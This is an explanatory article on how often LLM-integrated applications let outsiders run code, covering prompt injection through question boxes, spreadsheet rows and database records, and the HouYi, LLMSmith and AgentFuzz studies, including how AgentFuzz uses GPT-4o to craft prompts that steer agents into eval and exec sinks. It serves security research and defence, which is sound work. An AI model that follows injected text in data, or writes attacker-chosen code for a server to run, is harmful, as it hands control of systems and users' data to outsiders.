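# How often applications built on language models can be made to run an attacker's code

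## How model output becomes running code

Remote code execution (RCE) is a security flaw that lets an outsider run code of their choosing on a server. Some applications built on large language models can have this flaw because they ask a model to write a short program, run the program on their own server, and show the user the result. Anyone who can steer what the model writes may be able to run commands on that server.

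Since 2023 several research teams have tried to measure how common this is, and their figures differ widely. Three of the surveys have different lead authors named Liu, so they are easiest to tell apart by their tools' names. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) attacked 36 applications with a tool called HouYi (*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*). Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) built LLMSmith (*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*), and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFuzz (*Make Agent Defeat Agent*).

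A large language model (LLM) takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text. The output can be ordinary language, tables or program code, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The model cannot run that code itself; as Reiner explains in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (2024), conventional software outside the model has to do it. An LLM-integrated application is conventional software that sends user input to an LLM and acts on the reply. Its developers usually start from a framework, a reusable library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex that supplies ready-made prompts and code for handling the model's replies.

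Language models may fail at mathematical problems when they have to answer directly, so developers let them write programs instead. A framework can ask the model for code that solves the problem, then run that code and return the result.

### One harmless request

LlamaIndex's developer guide *Pandas Query Engine* contains a complete example. Pandas is a Python library for working with tables, called dataframes. The table in the example lists the populations of three cities: Toronto (2,930,000), Tokyo (13,960,000) and Berlin (3,645,000). The user asks which city has the highest population.

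The framework does not send the question alone. It inserts the question into a prompt template, a text with gaps that the developers wrote in advance. The template tells the model that it is working with a dataframe called `df`, shows the top of the table, and asks for executable Python whose last line is an expression that Python's `eval` function can take. The model replies with one line:

`df['city'][df['population'].idxmax()]`

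This expression finds the row with the largest population and returns the city in that row. It is only text until the framework passes it to `eval`. Python then evaluates it, and the user sees "Tokyo".

Python's `eval` function computes the value of a single expression, and `exec` runs whole programs. Security researchers call both sinks, meaning functions that do something dangerous with their input. LangChain's Python tool runs every line except the last with `exec`, then computes the last line with `eval` to get a value to report. In an example from LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration*, a user asks how many rows a table of Titanic passengers has. The model writes `df.shape[0]`, the tool returns 891, and the model puts the number into a sentence.

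Another question on the same page asks for the square root of the passengers' average age. The model wrote a line that used Python's `math` library without loading it, so Python returned an error. The framework passed the error back to the model, the model wrote a line to load the library, and the framework ran that line too. The user had not asked for a library and had no chance to approve the line.

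A call chain is the sequence of function calls that leads from an application's input to a sink. In LangChain's case, the application calls a function that creates an agent, which is software that lets a model choose actions and see their results. The agent passes the user's question to the model, then passes the model's reply to the Python tool, which calls `exec`.

Some call chains start from features that do not look like programming. Reiner describes a calculator in LoLLMs, a program for using various models. Its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, describes a function called `calculate`. The model replies with the function's name and a formula in a fixed format, and Python code extracts the formula and passes it to `eval`. Liu and colleagues, the AgentFuzz team, found a document-search tool that passed part of its search text to `eval`. Such tools can also run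 in a separate program, an MCP server, which makes them available to a model through the Model Context Protocol.

### Where an outsider's text enters

The finished prompt mixes the developer's instructions, rows from the table and the user's question, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. When the framework runs the code in the model's reply, the attacker tries to make the model write the attacker's program instead of the analysis.

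The direct way in is the question box. On a public website, every visitor can type there.

An attacker can reach the model indirectly through a document. By default, LangChain's code copies the first five rows of the table into the prompt, so whoever filled in those rows has written part of the prompt. If an accountant uploads a supplier's spreadsheet and asks for a total, the supplier's text goes to the model along with the question. Text from later rows can also reach the model, because LangChain's agent returns the output of each program to it, and that output may include the contents of a cell. LlamaIndex's engine can also send a result back to the model, but only to have it word the answer, and the framework does not run the model's second reply as code.

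Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a stored version of the attack. An attacker adds a record to a database, and when another user asks a chatbot about job postings, the record leads the chatbot to answer that there are none. From classic web flaws, they conclude more broadly that the model usually carries the attacker's text to a component that was already unsafe with untrusted input, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Their study excludes model-written programs, but a call to `exec` fits that description well.

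### Four claims that need different evidence

A headline about RCE in LLM applications may rest on any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that a framework contains a path from model output to a sink, a function that can execute code. A tester can establish this from the source code, or sometimes from the documentation alone. LlamaIndex warns that its engine makes arbitrary code execution possible, and advises against production use without virtual machines or heavy sandboxing, which is meant to limit what running code can reach. LangChain tells developers not to use `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` with untrusted inputs, and the function stops with an error unless they enable `allow_dangerous_code`. Automated searches for these paths are judged by precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the tool reports. The LLMSmith team extracted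 51 call chains from 11 frameworks and separately tested 51 applications, but the matching numbers are a coincidence.

A path from model output to running code can also stay open after an official fix. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, used LangChain's dataframe agent in a prototype and asked the firm Include Security to review it. The agent had a known flaw with a CVE, or public identifier, and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. The public record recommended an upgrade, but Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* reports that LangChain's developers had moved the code to an experimental directory, where the reviewers found it still exploitable. LangChain no longer maintains that experimental package.

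The next condition is exposure, which means that an application uses the path and lets text from outsiders reach it. An analyst who runs LangChain's example on her own laptop, with her own questions and data, has the path but no exposure, while a website that puts the same agent behind a public chat box has both. *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a case in Langflow, a tool for assembling LLM applications from ready-made blocks. Langflow's developers hard-coded LangChain's option for accepting the risk to "on" in the spreadsheet block and gave users no setting to change it. Anyone who connected a chat input to that block therefore accepted the risk, whether or not they knew it.

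Only a test on the running application can show whether exposure lets an outsider run code on the server. The model may refuse the attacker's request, or a long template may make the request ineffective. A sandbox may confine the program. In two of the applications that the LLMSmith team tested, the program ran in the visitor's own browser, not on the server. Defences may also fail. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reviewed an internal analytics workflow with the same design as the city example and found a way around the code checks in its library.

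The test also needs a definition of success, because some applications run code as part of their normal work, as when a spreadsheet assistant calculates an average. It becomes RCE when the outsider chooses code that the developer never meant to allow, so LLMSmith looked for the output of operating-system commands. A tester may then try for a reverse shell, a connection that the compromised server opens to the attacker, who can use it to type commands. Sandboxed services are harder to classify, since their purpose may be to run strangers' programs. AgentFuzz points out that code confined to a container, a common kind of sandbox, may still be able to steal the key that the application uses to pay for its model.

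The fourth claim is that someone has carried out such an attack. Evidence for this has to come from server logs, incident reports or victims. A vulnerability can have a CVE entry with a score of 9.8 without ever having been exploited. The LLMSmith researchers ran commands on other people's live applications, but as testers who reported what they found. None of the three surveys set out to count attacks by anyone else.

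### Why 31 of 36 is not an RCE rate

In the HouYi study, Liu and colleagues tested 36 applications from SuperTools, a directory of AI products, as black-box applications, meaning without access to their source code. HouYi used each application's answers to guess its hidden instructions, then wrote prompts designed to make the model treat the attacker's text as a new request instead of material to process.

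The team had five goals and tried each one five times:

- reveal the application's hidden prompt
- write a sorting program in Python
- add a fixed word to the end of a reply
- write a promotional email
- persuade users to give their ages

The team counted an application as vulnerable if any of the goals succeeded even once. They reported that 31 of the 36 applications (86.1%) were vulnerable, which matches the study's full list of results. Ten vendors confirmed the findings.

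The applications produced the sorting program, the output that sounds closest to code execution, as text. All 31 vulnerable applications did so at least twice in five attempts, and 29 did so every time. The team did not check whether any application ran the program, and the test could not distinguish an application that runs replies with `exec` from one that only displays them. The attacker gained a hidden prompt or free use of a model at the owner's expense, neither of which compromises the server. For Parea, a tool that improves users' prompts, the team put the possible loss at $259.20 a day, assuming 90,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) every minute at $0.002 per thousand.

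Prompt injection is a weaker finding than RCE because it shows only that an outsider can control what the model writes. RCE also requires that the application passes that text to a sink that executes it, and that no filter or sandbox stops the attack. Some RCE attacks are not clearly prompt injection. Liu and colleagues found that with LangChain an attacker could simply ask for a piece of code to be run. This request doesn't override the developer's instructions, since the developer set up the agent to run Python.

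How often injection succeeds also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Before building HouYi, its developers tried older injection prompts on ten of the 36 applications and partly succeeded on two. HouYi succeeded on eight of the same ten.

### Flaws that bypass the model

An LLM application is also a web application, with endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other software. Langflow has had one flaw that attackers could exploit through an endpoint alone and another that works through the model's output. In 2023, the LLMSmith team reported that an attacker could send code to Langflow's code-validation endpoint and have it reach `exec` without involving a model. In the spreadsheet flaw of 2026, the attacker writes a prompt, the model's reply calls the Python tool, and the tool runs the code.

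Both attacks have the same result, but they need completely different repairs. A better-behaved model or a stricter prompt might make the spreadsheet attack fail more often, but it would not protect the endpoint. Testers also have to repeat an attack prompt, because it may fail once and succeed on the next attempt, whereas a request to a faulty endpoint should work the same way each time.

A survey that counts flaws triggered through model output together with flaws triggered in other ways doesn't measure only what model output can do. Of the 20 framework flaws LLMSmith lists, an attacker triggers one by a direct request to an endpoint and two through a file the framework loads. The other 17 work through prompts. In the two file flaws, the framework itself executes something in the file, whereas in the case of the supplier's spreadsheet described above, the model reads the text and writes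 code in response.

The two best-known results also count different things. In the LLMSmith survey, first published in 2023, Liu and colleagues exploited 17 of 51 live applications (33%), 16 through RCE and one through SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a database command. In the AgentFuzz survey of 2025, Liu and colleagues ran 20 popular open-source agents themselves and found at least one exploitable flaw in 14 (70%). The LLMSmith figure counts deployed websites that the researchers managed to attack, while the AgentFuzz figure counts software packages with any of several kinds of flaw, some of which don't let an attacker run code. The higher percentage is therefore not evidence that the problem grew.

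## Choosing which applications to test

Nobody keeps a register of deployed LLM applications, so each research team has to build its own list. The list can affect the result as much as the attacks do. A team that starts from programs with a known path to `exec` should find flaws far more often than one that starts from every chatbot on the web.

### LLMSmith's 51 applications

For the LLMSmith survey, Liu and colleagues looked only for web applications, where a successful attack reaches a server. They wanted applications that might use the framework functions in which they had already found flaws, rather than LLM applications in general.

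They looked for white-box applications on GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. They searched for repositories, or project folders, that contained any of six functions:

- LangChain's `create_csv_agent`, `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, `create_spark_dataframe_agent` and `PALChain`
- LlamaIndex's `PandasQueryEngine`
- `PandasAI`, from a library of the same name that answers questions about tables

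A prompt can lead to remote code execution (RCE) through any of the six functions. The team had identified 18 functions of this general kind across 11 frameworks, and chose these six because they come from well-known frameworks, which should have the most users.

The search returned 453 repositories. A repository holds an application's source code, which may not be running anywhere. To find running copies, the team collected the web addresses in each repository's description and README file (its introductory page), which gave 2,398 addresses. Only 4 of 100 randomly chosen addresses hosted an application. The team therefore wrote a filter to remove addresses that:

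- pointed to a file, such as an image
- belonged to a social network
- came from a framework's own repository
- were not on a hosting service that the team associated with LLM applications, such as Streamlit

The filter left 157 addresses, of which 65 hosted applications. The team checked these by hand and dropped any that did not work, admitted only approved beta testers, or contained none of the risky functions. That left 24 white-box applications to test.

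The filter probably removed some real applications too. If 4% of the original addresses hosted one, there were about 96 in total, and 65 remained after filtering. Four hits are too few for a reliable estimate, but the hosting rule would certainly exclude an application that ran on a company's own domain.

To find black-box applications, the team extracted keywords from the descriptions of the GitHub projects, grouped them with GPT-3.5, and used the resulting keywords to search two directories of AI products, There's An AI For That and TopAI.tools. It also found some applications on social networks. The keywords that led to the most tested applications were "data analysis" (16) and "data science" (14), with some overlap.

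This produced 136 applications, and the team tested 27 of them. It dropped the others because they required beta access, payment or a complicated registration, because their pages did not work, or for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues do not say how many they dropped for each reason.

Liu and colleagues later found GitHub repositories for eight black-box applications and could check their code. An earlier version of the study, from September 2023, suggests that these eight are among the final 24 white-box applications. It lists the same total of 51, divided into 16 white-box, 27 black-box and 8 "gray-box" applications. In that version, 11 of the 27 black-box applications came from links in GitHub repositories, which would mean that the GitHub search supplied 27 of the 51 applications and the keyword search supplied 24. "White-box" therefore means that the team could read an application's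 code, and does not reliably show how the team found the application.

Both versions report the same totals for successful attacks, so the often-quoted 2024 result describes applications from 2023. The same search today would probably return a different set of applications.

### AgentFuzz's 20 agents and Shen's 50

Two later studies ranked projects by stars, which GitHub users give to projects that they like or want to find again.

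For AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for keywords such as "LLM" and "AI Agent" and sorted the results by stars. They required more than 1,000 stars and checked by hand that each project offered a web service. They selected 20 open-source agents, 13 of which had more than 10,000 stars. AutoGPT had the most, with 168,793, and OpenAgents had the fewest, with 4,013, still well above the minimum. The team does not explain why it stopped at 20 or how many candidates it rejected.

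Other researchers can at least check the list, since the AgentFuzz team published the address and version of every agent. The LLMSmith team hid the names of live applications in its examples to protect their owners. The AgentFuzz team had less reason to hide names because it tested local copies, which also meant that no website could block its tests. However, tests on local copies don't show how many people run an agent on a public server, or with what settings.

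In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues took the 100 most-starred GitHub results for "llm agent" and added projects from two curated lists. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and projects that were not agent applications. Of the 123 left, they kept the 50 with the most stars, citing research cost and the projects' influence. They then collected 221 flaws that other people had already reported in the CVE database, the projects' security advisories or public bug reports, rather than attacking the applications themselves.

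The studies also differ in what they count as an application. Shen and colleagues include LangChain and LlamaIndex, which the LLMSmith team treats as frameworks. The AgentFuzz study counts AutoGPT, Langflow, PandasAI and Vanna as applications, while the LLMSmith study counts them as frameworks. A flaw in a framework matters only in applications that expose it, so the percentage of these projects that are vulnerable is a poor guide to the percentage of deployed applications that are.

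### Searching by risky function

Choosing applications by searching for risky functions leaves out most applications that never run code written by a model. The resulting sample therefore overstates the share of all deployed LLM applications in which an outsider can run code, probably by a lot.

LLMSmith's results seem to depend partly on which applications were tested. Liu and colleagues exploited 14 of the 24 white-box applications but only 3 of the 27 black-box ones. They attribute the gap to readable source code, which helps an attacker find flaws and plan around defences. That is probably part of the reason, but the white-box applications all had a risky function in their code, while 9 of the black-box applications could not run code at all. There would therefore be a gap even if reading the source code did not help an attacker.

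The search also misses vulnerable applications whose developers call `exec` themselves, use a less popular framework or write in a language other than Python. These omissions reduce the number of vulnerable applications found, but not necessarily the percentage.

A search by function is still a good choice for the narrower question of how often an outsider can exploit an application that uses one of these functions. Someone who maintains such an application may care more about that figure than the average for all chatbots.

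The count of repositories is much less useful. Liu and colleagues checked 50 of the 453 by hand and found 19 applications, only 5 of which were publicly deployed. At that rate, about 45 of the 453 repositories would contain a publicly deployed application. Reporting "453 vulnerable applications" would therefore overstate the number of publicly deployed applications about tenfold, even before testing whether any of them could be attacked.

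### Ranking by stars

The effect of stars depends on what the study counts.

When researchers attack the software themselves, choosing the applications with the most stars probably lowers the share found vulnerable, because popular projects have more contributors and more outsiders looking for flaws. With AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues found flaws in 7 of the 13 agents with more than 10,000 stars and in all 7 of the less popular ones, though with only 20 agents the difference could be due to chance.

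However, popular projects also tend to grow as they gain features, and each new tool may add another sink. The agents with flaws had a median of about 14,800 lines of code, compared with 7,300 for the six without. But AgentFuzz found no flaws in Dify, which had almost 118,000 lines, the most of any agent in the study.

Ranking applications by stars raises the count in a study of recorded flaws, such as Shen's, because security researchers prefer to look for flaws in well-known projects. AgentFuzz is an example of this. An obscure agent may have no CVE entries only because no one has looked for flaws in it.

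Many agents run code, so a sample found by searching for "agent" should contain more dangerous paths than a sample of all LLM applications.

Choosing by stars can also bring in the wrong kind of project. According to *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), a reanalysis of an earlier GitHub study, this method had added 18 variants of bitcoin and a popular list of type definitions with no runnable code to the earlier study's sample. The same problem can arise with LLM agents, because developers often copy a successful project and change it slightly. Near-copies share flaws, so testing ten of them provides much less evidence than testing ten independent applications.

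### Dropping paid and registration-only services

The LLMSmith team dropped 109 of its 136 black-box candidates, or 80%. Here the direction is hard to call.

Leaving out companies that charge for their service could raise the measured share of exploitable applications, because those companies can afford security staff and a proper sandbox. It could also lower the share, because a paid data-analysis service is more likely to run code than a free demonstration that only passes questions to a model. I don't trust either guess much, and enough applications were left out to change the result greatly. The team exploited 3 of the 27 applications it tested, so the true number among all 136 could in principle be anywhere from 3 to 112.

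Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who can sign up as an ordinary user and pay for the model's use. This seems realistic, since a payment page does not keep out a real attacker. An authorised study could also pay for access if it budgeted for accounts and obtained the owners' permission. It should also record why it excluded each application, because an attacker can still use a service that costs $20 a month, but not one whose link is dead.

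Liu and colleagues meant to exclude broken applications from their LLMSmith tests, but 13 of the 51 they tested failed with errors. They count these 13 as not exploitable, which lowers their reported rate of exploitable applications.

### Leaving out companies' internal tools

All three studies found applications through public repositories, public directories or social networks, so they miss the assistants that companies build for their own staff and never publish.

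Strangers usually cannot type into an internal tool, so leaving internal tools out probably raises the share of applications that a stranger can exploit directly. It may also lower the share that would run an attacker's code once the attacker's text got in, because developers who trust their users may not bother with a sandbox. That text can still reach an internal tool indirectly, for example in a supplier's spreadsheet. NVIDIA's team broke into an internal analytics workflow, which shows that this can happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

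Other research on public code has the same limit. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), part of a dispute over a large GitHub study, restricts that study's conclusions to open-source projects on GitHub because commercial software may have different errors.

### Drawing a random sample

A random sample would avoid several of these problems, but researchers who study repositories seldom use one. Of the 287 papers covered by the review *How are Software Repositories Mined?* (2022), only 38 used any random sampling, often after an earlier selection.

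*Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) explains that a random draw requires a list of everything that could be drawn, and that such a list is hard to get from GitHub. A team can pick random project numbers and keep the projects that fit, but most of the projects picked would have nothing to do with language models.

#### Projects that depend on a package

A better starting point is a list of projects that use an LLM package. *LLMAppHub* (Wu, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 33,001 repositories that use LLM services or frameworks. A team could randomly sample it without first deciding which functions are dangerous.

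The main drawback would be the labour required. If one repository in ten had a public website, as in LLMSmith's hand check, a team would have to inspect about 1,000 repositories to find 100 live applications. The true share could be lower, since that check covered only projects with risky functions.

Local testing would avoid the search for websites. Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz took an average of 3.45 processor hours per agent and cost at most about $7 per agent in model fees at early 2025 prices. Testing 100 applications at those rates would take only about 345 processor hours and cost at most about $690. But the team also had to prepare each agent by hand, and small, poorly documented projects may take longer to install than well-known ones.

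Most projects in a random draw would be obscure. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers 116,211 repositories in which AI agents had proposed code changes, and 80.7% of them had no stars. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have contained about 2,421 projects with no stars and only 95 with ten or more. The study instead drew 1,000 from each band of popularity, using a fixed rule and a published starting value so that others could repeat the draw. A survey of remote code execution could sample the same way, then weight each band's results by the number of projects in that band.

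Ready-made search tools can exclude obscure projects without the user noticing. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (2026) relied on a search engine that covers only repositories with at least ten stars. In the population of 116,211 projects, that minimum alone would remove about 97%. The study then required 100 stars, 100 commits (saved changes) and recent activity, and drew 10,000 of the remaining 116,013 repositories at random. Its median project had 211 stars, while the median AgentFuzz agent had about 14,600. These filters are a reasonable compromise for a study of maintained software, as long as nobody presents the result as a rate for all of GitHub.

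Obscure projects are not always worth testing. The 2019 reanalysis that criticised choosing projects by their GitHub stars also rejected plain random sampling, because GitHub contains many duplicates and throwaway projects. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (Gorostidi and Cabot, 2024) recommends choosing a sample by traits that matter to the research question, and popularity may not be one of them. For remote code execution, I think the useful traits are whether the application runs code written by a model, whether strangers can reach it, and where it is hosted.

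A sample based on packages would still miss closed-source products, private repositories and applications that contact a model without a recognised package.

#### Entries in an application directory

A directory that lists applications instead of code saves testers much of the searching. For *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 LLM applications from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and applications. Each record can include the application's description, its number of likes, the dates of its first and last changes, and a requirements file that names the Python libraries it needs. A tester could draw applications at random and check their requirements files for LangChain or LlamaIndex.

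A sample drawn from Hugging Face's collection would include many applications that never run code, since the collection covers 36 categories, including style transfer. It would also miss most companies that run products on their own websites. Because Hugging Face hosts the applications, its restrictions could affect many results at once, and the test might measure the platform's sandbox more than the developers' precautions.

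A commercial directory such as There's An AI For That would reach more paid products. But if a team kept LLMSmith's exclusions and lost 80% of its candidates, it would have to draw about 500 applications to test 100. Paying for access would let the team keep many of the excluded applications, but it would then need a budget for subscriptions and permission from hundreds of owners.

#### A company's own inventory

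A company can measure its own risk more easily, because it can list the LLM applications that its staff and customers use, authorise the tests and include the internal tools that public surveys miss. The hard part is making the list complete, because employees may have built assistants without telling the security team. The results would not generalise to other companies, but they would cover the applications that the company can fix.

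## Finding code paths from model output to an interpreter

Once a team has chosen its applications, it can search each one for a path from the model's reply to a sink. Static analysis reads the source code without running it. It is fast and covers parts of a program that seldom run, but it can report paths that no attacker could use. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what happens. This gives stronger evidence but requires a working copy of the application and an input that reaches the sink.

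LLMSmith searches frameworks using static analysis, and people then check what it finds. AgentFuzz also uses static analysis to choose its targets, but then tests them in a running agent.

### LLMSmith's backward search

With LLMSmith, Liu and colleagues looked for framework functions that developers call directly, that involve a language model, and that end up running code from the model's reply or the user's input. To find them, the team tried using PyCG, an existing tool for Python, to map every function call in a framework and then looking for routes to `exec`. PyCG still had no result after 24 hours on LangChain, which had more than 1,600 Python files.

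LLMSmith avoids mapping everything by starting at the sink and working backwards:

1. Take a sink, such as `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run` (which starts another program), as the current function.
2. Search the framework's files for the current function's name.
3. Use PyCG to map the calls in the matching files only.
4. Find a function that calls the current one and add it to the chain.
5. Make that caller the current function and go back to step 2.
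6. Stop at a function that developers are meant to call, or when no caller is left.

In LangChain, a search for `exec` leads to the file that defines the Python tool. The map of that file shows that `PythonAstREPLTool._run` calls `exec`. LLMSmith must then find the callers of `_run`, but searching for the name is not enough because the call is implicit. An `AgentExecutor`, the object that passes messages between the model and its tools, runs whichever tool the model has picked.

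In such cases, LLMSmith uses the class (a template for objects) that the function belongs to. It lists the related classes and looks for where the framework creates an object from one of them. For `_run`, this leads to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which loads the Python tool and returns an `AgentExecutor`. Developers call that function directly, so the chain is complete.

The rule does not catch every implicit call. LLMSmith resolved six of the eight that the team counted in its chains, which gives the study's false-negative rate of 25%. That rate covers only calls the team knew about, so it doesn't measure how many chains LLMSmith missed altogether.

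LLMSmith extracted 51 chains from the 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. PyCG finished on only seven of the frameworks, where it found 13 chains to LLMSmith's 27. The average chain length in each framework was between two and six functions, and the longest chain, in Langflow, had 12.

### Two false-positive rates for the same 51 chains

The LLMSmith study gives a false-positive rate of 2.0% in one place and 13.7% in another. Liu and colleagues do not show the calculation, but the figures are consistent with 1 of 51 and 7 of 51.

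The lower rate measures errors in extracting chains. It suggests that LLMSmith put together one chain that does not exist in the code, probably because two functions had the same name. The higher rate, 13.7%, is the share of chains through which the team could not run arbitrary code, seven of the 51. In some of these, the chain was real but an outsider could not change what reached the sink. In others, the framework had a defence, such as Auto-GPT's practice of running code in a separate container. The higher rate is more useful for estimating how many reports would turn out to be flaws.

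The gap exists because a call chain shows which function calls which, but not what data passes between them. Suppose a function receives a user's question and also uses `eval` on a fixed formula the developer wrote. A chain leads from the question to `eval`, but the user cannot change the formula. Ruling out such cases requires checking at each step whether the user's text or the model's reply ends up in the sink's input.

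Software can also follow the data through a chain, but the LLMSmith team judged automatic data-flow analysis too complex and slow for frameworks of this size. They had only 51 chains to check, so they could follow the data by hand. This was sensible for 11 frameworks, but it would not work for a survey that produced thousands of chains.

### Twenty flaws in the frameworks

The 51 chains led back to 18 functions, in which the team counted 20 flaws. Nineteen allow remote code execution, and one lets an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The flaws are in ten of the 11 frameworks searched, since Auto-GPT had two chains but no flaw, though the study describes them as flaws in 11 frameworks.

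The number of flaws depends on what the team counts as one flaw. The team counts three LangChain functions that create agents as three flaws, although they share a single CVE. It counts LlamaIndex's `PandasQueryEngine` twice because it found a way around the developers' fix for the first flaw. Langflow and LlamaIndex each had two flaws, but Langflow had 11 chains and LlamaIndex had three, so a study that counted chains would make Langflow look much worse.

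These results are now history. The team tested LangChain 0.0.232, for example, which predates the `allow_dangerous_code` setting.

### How AgentFuzz tests a running agent

Liu and colleagues presented AgentFuzz at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software with many generated inputs and watches for faults. Ordinary fuzzers make small random changes to an input, such as flipping a bit. This works badly on an agent, because changing a few letters in a request will seldom make the model choose a different tool. AgentFuzz instead uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write and revise requests.

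For example, the flawed document-search tool mentioned earlier passed text to `eval` only if the search text contained a certain marker word. The tool was called `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck` because it also checked the user's permission to see the documents.

#### Finding sinks

AgentFuzz starts with a list of dangerous functions, which can run Python code or operating-system commands, query a database, fetch a web address or fill in a page template. CodeQL, a code-analysis tool from GitHub, finds every place where the agent's code calls one of these functions. AgentFuzz tests each of these places, called sink locations, separately.

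From each location, AgentFuzz traces the callers backwards as far as it can. In the document-search example, it gets only one step, from `eval` to the tool's search function, because the agent chooses its tools at run time and no line of code calls that function explicitly. This matters less than it would for a purely static analyzer, because AgentFuzz mainly needs the names in the call chain.

#### Generating prompts

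Developers usually name a tool after what it does, partly so that the model can choose the right one. AgentFuzz gives GPT-4o the names in the chain and one worked example, which turns a chain from a calculator to `eval` into a request to do some arithmetic. GPT-4o infers what the tool is for, writes a request that should make the agent use it, and checks that the request matches the tool. This gives AgentFuzz one starting prompt for each chain.

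#### Scoring prompts

The agent runs each prompt while AgentFuzz records which functions execute. Each prompt then receives a score:

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P

S is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the purpose of the target. D is 1 divided by the number of steps between the sink and the nearest point that the run reached, or 0 if AgentFuzz has found no route. P is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already picked the prompt, plus 0.1 for each time it has picked any prompt for the same chain.

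Suppose a prompt has a rating of 8 and got within four steps of the sink. AgentFuzz has already picked the prompt once and its chain three times. The prompt's score is 4 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 3.625. Without the 0.5 penalty, AgentFuzz might keep trying the same promising prompt forever.

GPT-4o's rating can add up to 5 points, while a run that stops one step from the sink gets only 0.5 for distance, so the ranking depends mostly on GPT-4o's judgement. The team's tests support that choice. Using distance alone, without the rating, AgentFuzz found 27 of its 34 flaws, only one more than when it picked prompts at random.

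#### Changing prompts

AgentFuzz takes the prompt with the highest score and changes it in one of two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, GPT-4o rewrites the request. For example, a request to search for documents might become one to search with a permission check. GPT-4o also sees the earlier attempts and their scores, so it can avoid repeating a mistake.

If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the code path, AgentFuzz changes the data in the request instead. GPT-4o decides which of the two changes to make.

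#### Solving conditions in the code

AgentFuzz uses concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") to get past a condition. It runs the tool with real values and records formulas for how each value depends on the tool's input. A program called Z3 then solves the formulas. In the document-search example, the solution shows that the text must contain the marker word and that `eval` receives the part after a colon.

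To get the new value into the prompt, AgentFuzz looks for the longest piece of text that appears in both the prompt and the tool's input, then replaces it in the prompt. This relies on models usually copying data from a request into a tool unchanged, so the replacement might fail if the model paraphrased the data.

#### Detecting a hit

When a run reaches the sink, AgentFuzz puts a harmless test value into the prompt, such as a command that prints a number, and monitors the dangerous functions. It reports a flaw only if the test value reaches one of them as part of the code to run. The agent might still refuse a harmful command, so the AgentFuzz team tested exploitation separately.

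Each sink location gets at most five minutes. For 828 locations, that adds up to 69 hours, the same as the total processing time the team reports. Processing time therefore depends more on how many dangerous calls an agent contains than on how long its code is. The team's average of 121.8 minutes to expose a flaw is this total divided by 34, so it includes time spent on agents where the team found nothing.

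### What the 34 flaws were

AgentFuzz tested 828 sink locations in the 20 agents and found 34 flaws across 14 of the agents. The researchers checked every report by hand and found no false positives. Their appendix gives the type of each flaw, so the code execution flaws can be separated from the rest.

| Type of flaw | What the attacker controls | Flaws | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Python code that the agent runs | 13 | 7 |
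| Command injection | Operating-system commands | 5 | 5 |
| Template injection | A page template that the server fills in | 2 | 1 |
| Server-side request forgery | Web addresses that the server contacts | 10 | 8 |
| SQL injection | Database commands | 4 | 4 |

Code and command injection together account for 18 of the 34 flaws. The count rises to 20 with the two template flaws, both in AutoGPT, which arguably belong in the same group because the team used one to run a system command.

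The 18 flaws are in ten agents, or eleven if AutoGPT is counted. RagFlow, TaskingAI and Agent-Zero had only request forgery or SQL injection flaws. The share of agents with a flaw that can run code or commands is therefore 50% or 55%, compared with 70% for a flaw of any kind. Quoting the 70% as an RCE rate overstates that rate by at least 15 percentage points.

Bisheng alone had seven of the 34 flaws, all code or command injection, so the number of affected agents is a better measure of how common the problem is than the number of flaws.

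### LLMSmith and AgentFuzz on the same agents

Liu and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents. It reported 10 real flaws, all of which AgentFuzz also found, and 332 false positives. Its precision was 2.9%, compared with 100% for AgentFuzz's 34 reports.

The claim that AgentFuzz is 33 times more precise comes from this comparison. However, LLMSmith's static search produces leads for a person to check, while AgentFuzz reports only what it has already triggered. A team using LLMSmith on these agents would have to check about 34 reports for each real flaw.

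LLMSmith did far better on frameworks, where 44 of its 51 chains (86%) were usable. The AgentFuzz team gives three reasons for the false reports on applications:

- Users often could not control what reached the sink.
- LLMSmith matches functions by name, so it sometimes linked functions that never call each other.
- Some developers had written their own checks on the input, which LLMSmith does not recognise.

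The first two also caused false reports on frameworks, so they don't explain the drop by themselves. Most likely, the two kinds of software use sinks differently. LangChain's dataframe agent exists to run code that a model writes, so a chain from it to `exec` will probably carry that code. An application also calls the same functions many times for routine work, such as starting a helper program with a fixed command, and a search that does not follow the data reports those calls too.

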